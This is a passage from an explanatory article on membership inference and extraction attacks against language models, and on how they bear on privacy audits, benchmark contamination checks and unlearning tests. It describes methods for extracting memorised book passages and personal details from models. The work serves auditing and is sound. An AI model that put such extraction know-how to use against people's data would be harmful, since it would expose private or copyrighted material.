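Even with the exact counterfactual, which no real attacker would have, the plain score correctly flags only 186 of the 4,832 members and wrongly flags 48 non-members. If 5% of the candidates were members, a flagged document would have a 17% chance of being a member.

Every attack without a reference model stays within 0.07 of chance. The best, the free-energy score with λ set to 1 and repeated tokens included, reaches 0.566. The free-energy idea therefore improves on LOSS in a randomised test, but this version catches only 1.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate.

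Separate thresholds help because training on some documents also changes the model's predictions for similar ones. About 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv papers, and even arXiv papers that the researchers did not insert became more probable, by 0.042 per token. Inserted arXiv papers gained only 0.023 more than that. A single threshold has to be high enough to exclude the arXiv papers that were not inserted, so it misses most members from other domains.

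When each domain has its own threshold, the plain score detects 52% of StackExchange posts, which are short and often formulaic, but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. An attacker needs known non-members from the same domain to set these thresholds. The domain rates are also less certain than the overall ones because each threshold depends on only a few non-members.

### Repetition, forgetting and further training

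Banaei and colleagues also inserted some arXiv papers several times. The average effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, and detection improved with it:

| Copies inserted | Members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 8 | 79% |

An attacker with the exact counterfactual can therefore identify most members once the model has trained on them somewhere between four and eight times. The percentages for repeated papers are rough, because there were only about 100 pairs for each number of copies, and the threshold depended on one or two non-members.

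The model forgets much of what it learns from a single copy. Documents from the first 4,000 training steps kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of the stage, compared with 82% for documents inserted after step 20,000. Yet early and late documents were about equally detectable at the end. The early documents had a larger effect at first because the learning rate was higher, which roughly cancelled the extra forgetting. These effects might not cancel under a different learning-rate schedule.

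Developers usually train a model further before release, to make it follow instructions and give preferred answers. When the researchers put both models through the official version of this process, 89% of the average effect remained. The AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697, while the share of members identified at a 1% false positive rate changed little, from 3.8% to 4.7%. However, the documents with the strongest signal before this training often no longer had the strongest signal afterwards.

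### Testing a collection instead of a document

By pooling many documents, an auditor can detect that a model trained on them even when the signal is too weak to identify any single one. With the exact counterfactual, 13 matched pairs give an 80% chance of detecting that the model trained on the inserted documents, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. The standardised score needs 7 pairs. The plain score needs 14 with a reference model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with the checkpoint from before mid-training.

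These small numbers depend on having comparable non-members. When Banaei and colleagues compared StackExchange posts with 13 arXiv papers that they had never inserted, the test wrongly identified the papers as members more than 99.9% of the time. Adding documents doesn't correct this error, because the difference between the domains affects every document. The researchers had chosen only the plain score in advance. They added the standardised score, the domain thresholds and the collection test later, so those results need confirmation on another model.

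### Weak imprint or blurred boundary?

Duan and colleagues gave two main explanations for the near-random scores: one pass over a huge corpus leaves little trace of any one text, and shared wording blurs the boundary between members and non-members.

The LiRA and OLMo 2 experiments both assigned texts at random and found a real but small effect from one exposure, which supports the first explanation. They also show that weak attacks caused part of the failure. On OLMo 2, LOSS has an AUC of 0.519, but subtracting the counterfactual's loss raises it to 0.767 for the same model and documents. MIMIR's attackers had no reference model nearly as good, so their scores understate how much of a trace training leaves.

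The evidence on blurring is less direct. Attacks without a reference fail on OLMo 2 even though the researchers removed documents that shared long passages with the training data, so these attacks can fail without such passages. But MIMIR measures overlap in 7-word and 13-word phrases, and a document can share many of those with the training data without sharing any 40-word passage. The change in arXiv papers that the model never trained on suggests a broader blurring, in which training on similar documents makes non-members look more like members. Neither experiment varied overlap while keeping everything else fixed, so we still don't know how much overlap contributes to MIMIR's scores.

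Both experiments also use models of at most about 1 billion parameters, while MIMIR's largest target has 12 billion. The LiRA scores show no steady trend with model size that could be extrapolated to larger models. The OLMo 2 experiment covers only the last 50 billion tokens of training, and each inserted document began at the start of a training window, which may have made it easier to detect. A document that a model processed once, early in pretraining, could leave a weaker trace. Testing this would have required repeating the 4-trillion-token pretraining stage, which the researchers could not afford.

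## What does the finding mean for privacy audits, contamination checks and unlearning tests?

### Privacy audits

An auditor who gets an AUC of 0.52 with LOSS learns little about whether the model is safe, because a stronger attack might still succeed, as one did on OLMo 2. Even a perfect attack would show only whether the model trained on one exact text. People who worry about their privacy usually care about the information in the text, whatever its wording.

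Duan and colleagues give the example of a company's launch date, which leaks as surely through the words "Q2 2025 release" as through a longer sentence. To test the attacks on reworded text, they had GPT-4 paraphrase members from ArXiv, Wikipedia and HackerNews while keeping the specific details. LOSS and the reference-based attack flagged at most 0.2% of the paraphrases at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary non-members, and at most 1.7% at a threshold that flags 10%.

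The attacks also missed nearly all of the unedited members, so paraphrasing hid little that they would otherwise have found. But they flagged the paraphrases even less often than texts the model had never processed, probably because GPT-4's phrasing is less typical of each source and so has a higher loss. Models can still retain facts across different wordings. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained models on several paraphrases of artificial biographies and could still infer personal details from the models. A "non-member" verdict on a sentence about someone is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the information.

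Extraction is a more direct test. The tester prompts the model with the start of a text and measures how likely the model is to continue it word for word. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 200 books and 14 models this way. They moved through each book 10 characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens at each step and multiplied the probabilities it assigned to the actual next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if the product was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

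The table shows how much of two novels lies in passages that a model would reproduce with at least 1% probability. All three models were trained on both books.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

Cooper and colleagues got Llama 3.1 70B to produce a nearly perfect copy of a whole Harry Potter book from the first few words of its first chapter. Yet they could extract only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, which includes that book. That figure is an average extraction rate rather than a membership score, but an AUC can hide the same kind of exception. If an attack ranks 999 of 1,000 members at random and places the other, a completely memorised text, above every non-member, that text raises the expected AUC by only 0.0005.

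In the last row, Pythia 12B, the largest model tested in MIMIR, reproduces almost none of a book that Llama 3.1 70B has memorised nearly completely. Near-random attack scores on Pythia are therefore weak evidence of what other models have memorised.

Successful extraction is also much stronger evidence than a membership flag. For a novel published after Llama 3.1 was trained, the model's chance of reproducing any given passage was below a ten-trillionth of one percent, except for the copyright notice and popular quotations. But failed extraction doesn't show that a text wasn't in the training data, since the same model reproduces almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*.

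Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) combined membership inference with data extraction in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*. They generated 20 possible continuations for each of 1,000 training passages and used membership scores to pick the one most likely to be the original. Most scores did about as well as choosing the continuation with the highest probability, so combining the methods added little. The researchers also cite a finding by Hayes and colleagues that a text's exposure to membership inference does not directly correlate with its risk of extraction. An auditor therefore needs to test for both membership inference and extraction.

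European regulators have to consider the risk to each individual as well as the average risk. The European Data Protection Board promotes consistent application of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) treats a model as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it, whether by direct extraction or through ordinary queries, is "insignificant" for any person in the training data. The opinion says membership inference may be possible in realistic scenarios, and *How anonymous is your AI model* (2024), a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, lists it among the attacks that developers should test against.

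An AUC near 0.5 is not enough to meet that standard, because it doesn't rule out a serious leak about one person. However, the EDPB limits the assessment to means "reasonably likely to be used", taking cost and available technology into account. An attack such as LiRA, which needs hundreds of training runs, might fall outside that limit.

A privacy audit that relies on membership scores should name the attack and any reference model, and explain where the non-member texts came from. It should give the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, along with the number of texts used to measure it. It should also report results for the most exposed people and include attempts to extract their data, both word for word and in paraphrase.

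### Contamination checks

If a benchmark maker suspects that a model was trained on the test questions, they could run a membership inference attack on each question, but the results would be hard to interpret. With 1,000 questions and a 1% false-positive rate, the attack would flag about 10 even if the model had trained on none of them. It may flag hardly more for a contaminated model, since most attacks on MIMIR catch only 1% or 2% of members. Many test questions are also shorter than MIMIR's texts, which makes them harder to classify.

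Comparing old benchmark questions with new ones can mislead a contamination check, because the attack may detect the difference in dates rather than whether the model trained on the questions. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues compared Wikipedia text from the Pile's validation split with articles from after the Pythia models were trained. The models had trained on neither group, but Min-K% Prob still separated the two with an AUC of about 0.7. A benchmark maker who compares questions from 2022 with questions from 2025 could get a similar score from a model that trained on neither.

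If the developer has published the training corpus, as with the Pile, a benchmark maker can search it for the benchmark's questions. Any match still needs checking, because a search index can report false ones. Duan and colleagues split their index into two halves, each with about a 0.6% chance of reporting a false match for a given 13-gram. A 200-word text contains 188 13-grams, so it would produce about two false matches even if it had no real ones. A search for exact phrases also misses translated or paraphrased questions.

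When the training corpus is secret, the order of a benchmark's questions can provide evidence of contamination. In 2023 Oren and colleagues proposed a test that needs only the model's probabilities. The tester joins the questions in their published order, computes the log-probability of the resulting text, and repeats this with the questions in random orders. A model that never trained on the benchmark should not systematically assign a higher probability to the published order. If that order is more probable than all of 99 random shuffles, the chance of such a result without contamination is 1 in 100.

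This reasoning holds only if the published order is arbitrary. If the questions go from easy to hard, or if related questions sit together, a model could assign that order a higher probability without having trained on it. The test also misses contamination if the developer shuffled the questions before training or trained on them as separate documents. Its result applies to the whole benchmark and doesn't identify which questions leaked.

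Dataset inference also pools evidence from many texts. The version by Maini and colleagues works as follows:

1. The data owner collects a suspect set, which the developer may have trained on, and a validation set of private texts from the same distribution, such as unpublished drafts. The owner divides each set into two parts, A and B.
2. A trusted third party with access to the model's probabilities runs many membership attacks on the A parts.
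3. A linear model learns which combination of attack scores best separates the suspect texts from the validation texts.
4. The third party applies that combination to the B parts and uses a t-test to check whether the suspect texts look more like members on average.

Separating A from B prevents a chance difference learned by the linear model from being counted as evidence. Learning how to combine the attacks also helps, because different attacks work on different kinds of text. On the Pile, 1,000 texts were enough to distinguish training data from validation data in every subset, with p-values below 0.1. Comparing two sets of validation data always gave p-values above 0.5, so there were no false positives. Still, a cut-off of 0.1 allows one false alarm in ten tests of models that weren't trained on the disputed text, which is too many for a serious accusation.

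The private validation set is the hardest requirement to meet. A benchmark maker can create one by writing all the questions together and randomly holding some back. An author whose book is already public probably can't create a suitable set, because finished chapters differ from drafts in quality and structure, and that difference could look like evidence of training.

### Can a membership score prove an accusation?

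Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that even a much better attack would not solve this problem. An accuser has to show that the result would be unlikely if the model had not trained on the text. That requires estimating how often the attack would still flag a model that the same developer had trained without the text. Measuring this directly would mean retraining the model many times, which an outsider has neither the training data nor the money to do.

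Accusers usually measure false positives on other texts instead, but that doesn't answer the question, because the disputed text may happen to be easy for the model to predict and the comparison texts all hard. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) had already reported that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. This related weakness gives an accused developer a way to challenge the evidence in court.

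Zhang and colleagues also object to comparisons with unpublished alternatives, because publishing a text changes what other people write. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia and reviews, but not on the novels, would assign a higher probability to the "Harry Potter" version than to the "Leo Osborne" version. The comparison would wrongly suggest that the model had trained on the books.

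This objection is more serious for copyright claims than for contamination checks. A publisher has to show that the developer used the book itself, whereas a benchmark maker also wants to know whether the answers reached the model through a discussion forum.

The researchers propose three kinds of evidence that avoid the problem. One is a random canary, a meaningless string that the owner picks from a large set of candidates and hides in the text before publication. Later, the owner ranks all the candidates by the model's loss. If the model never trained on the canary, every candidate is equally likely to be the one the owner picked, so

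false-positive rate ≤ k / N,

where N is the number of candidates and the owner makes an accusation only if the real canary is among the k with the lowest loss. With 1,000 candidates and k = 10, the rate is at most 1%, with no need to retrain anything. The ordering test has the same guarantee if the benchmark maker shuffled the questions at random before publishing them.

An owner can also watermark the text by using a secret key to favour certain words slightly. A model trained on the text picks up traces of that preference, which a statistical test can detect even if only 5% of the training text is watermarked. Both methods require the owner to act before publication. They limit false accusations but not missed cases, because a model may learn too little from one canary for the owner to detect it.

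The third kind of evidence, verbatim extraction, also works for texts that are already public. A model is very unlikely to produce a long, unusual passage by chance from a short prompt, because the passage has so many plausible alternatives. This argument is less exact than the one for canaries, since nobody can count those alternatives, but the tests by Cooper and colleagues on books published after training support it.

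Even proof of contamination doesn't show how much it inflated a benchmark score. Wei and colleagues deliberately trained models on test questions and found that the effect on unseen questions was unpredictable. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, the models did worse on slightly altered versions of questions they had trained on than on entirely new ones.

A contamination report should identify the comparison texts and explain why a model trained on neither those texts nor the test questions would give similar results on both. It should state the false-positive rate and the assumption behind it, such as a random order or a random held-out set. If the report claims that a benchmark score is inflated, it also needs separate evidence of the size of the inflation.

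### Unlearning tests

Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of particular training data without retraining the whole model. If it works, an attack should find no more trace of the data than it would in a model that never trained on it. MUSE, a benchmark for removing news articles and Harry Potter material, turns this idea into a score called PrivLeak:

PrivLeak = (AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retrained model) / AUC of the retrained model

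Both AUCs measure how well Min-K% Prob separates the texts to be forgotten from held-out texts. The retrained model is one trained from the start without the texts to be forgotten. A score of zero means that the attack does equally well on both models. With the forgotten texts counted as members, a positive score suggests that some trace remains. These examples use invented numbers:

| Data to forget | AUC before | AUC after | AUC of retrained model | PrivLeak after |
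|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining texts seen once | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning texts seen many times | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning texts older than the held-out texts | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.17 |

The fall from 0.52 to 0.50 in the first row is not evidence that unlearning worked. With 1,000 texts on each side, guessing could easily produce 0.52, so the attack had not clearly detected anything before unlearning. An unlearning method that did nothing would also have scored close to zero.

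The fall in the second row may show real forgetting, because the attack worked well beforehand. The third row has the same AUC after unlearning, but there it is too low. The attack would score 0.60 even on a model that never trained on the texts, because they are older than the held-out texts. The unlearned model predicts these texts less well than it should, which could reveal that someone tried to remove them. Only the AUC on the retrained model shows the right value.

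Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task, provides an easier test of unlearning than pretraining does. Duan and colleagues note that earlier studies with successful attacks often trained for more than 10 epochs, and that models retain recent data better. The fine-tuning dataset is also usually small, so researchers can repeat this stage without the texts to be forgotten. But Wei and colleagues point out that MUSE covers only fine-tuning. Good results on MUSE don't show that a method can remove something the model learned in pretraining.

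The Hubble models make it possible to test unlearning on pretraining data. They have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and come in two versions, a standard one and one whose training data also contains passages, biographies and test questions that the researchers inserted. The researchers randomly assigned each text a number of copies, from 0 to 256. The texts with no copies serve as non-members and differ from the members only by chance. The researchers also removed matching documents from the rest of the corpus, so they know roughly how often the model processed each text.

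This table gives the AUC of two attacks on passages from little-read books. The target is the 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies in training | LOSS | Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.545 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.620 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.813 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 0.987 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.949 |

When a text was inserted into the training data only once, the attacks do little better than guessing, as on MIMIR, so an unlearning test based on them would have almost no signal to measure. With 64 copies or more, they would clearly detect a failure to forget. The standard model never trained on the inserted texts, so its attack score is the target for a model that has unlearned them.

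Wei and colleagues tested three unlearning methods on texts that the model had processed 256 times. They tried to remove half of the texts and keep the rest, and judged the results by the model's loss on the book passages and its accuracy in completing the biographies. No method succeeded. All three made the model behave more like the standard model on the texts they were meant to remove, but they also worsened its performance on the texts they were meant to keep and on similar texts it had never trained on.

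A membership score alone could miss that damage. If unlearning raises the loss on the forgotten texts and the held-out texts until they are about equal, the AUC falls to 0.5 and the method appears to have succeeded.

An unlearning report should give the attack's AUC before and after unlearning, with margins of error, and the AUC for a model that never trained on the data. It should specify whether the model was trained on the data in pretraining or fine-tuning, and how many times it processed each text. It should also include results on similar texts that the model was supposed to keep, and tests of whether extraction or paraphrased questions can still recover the removed information.
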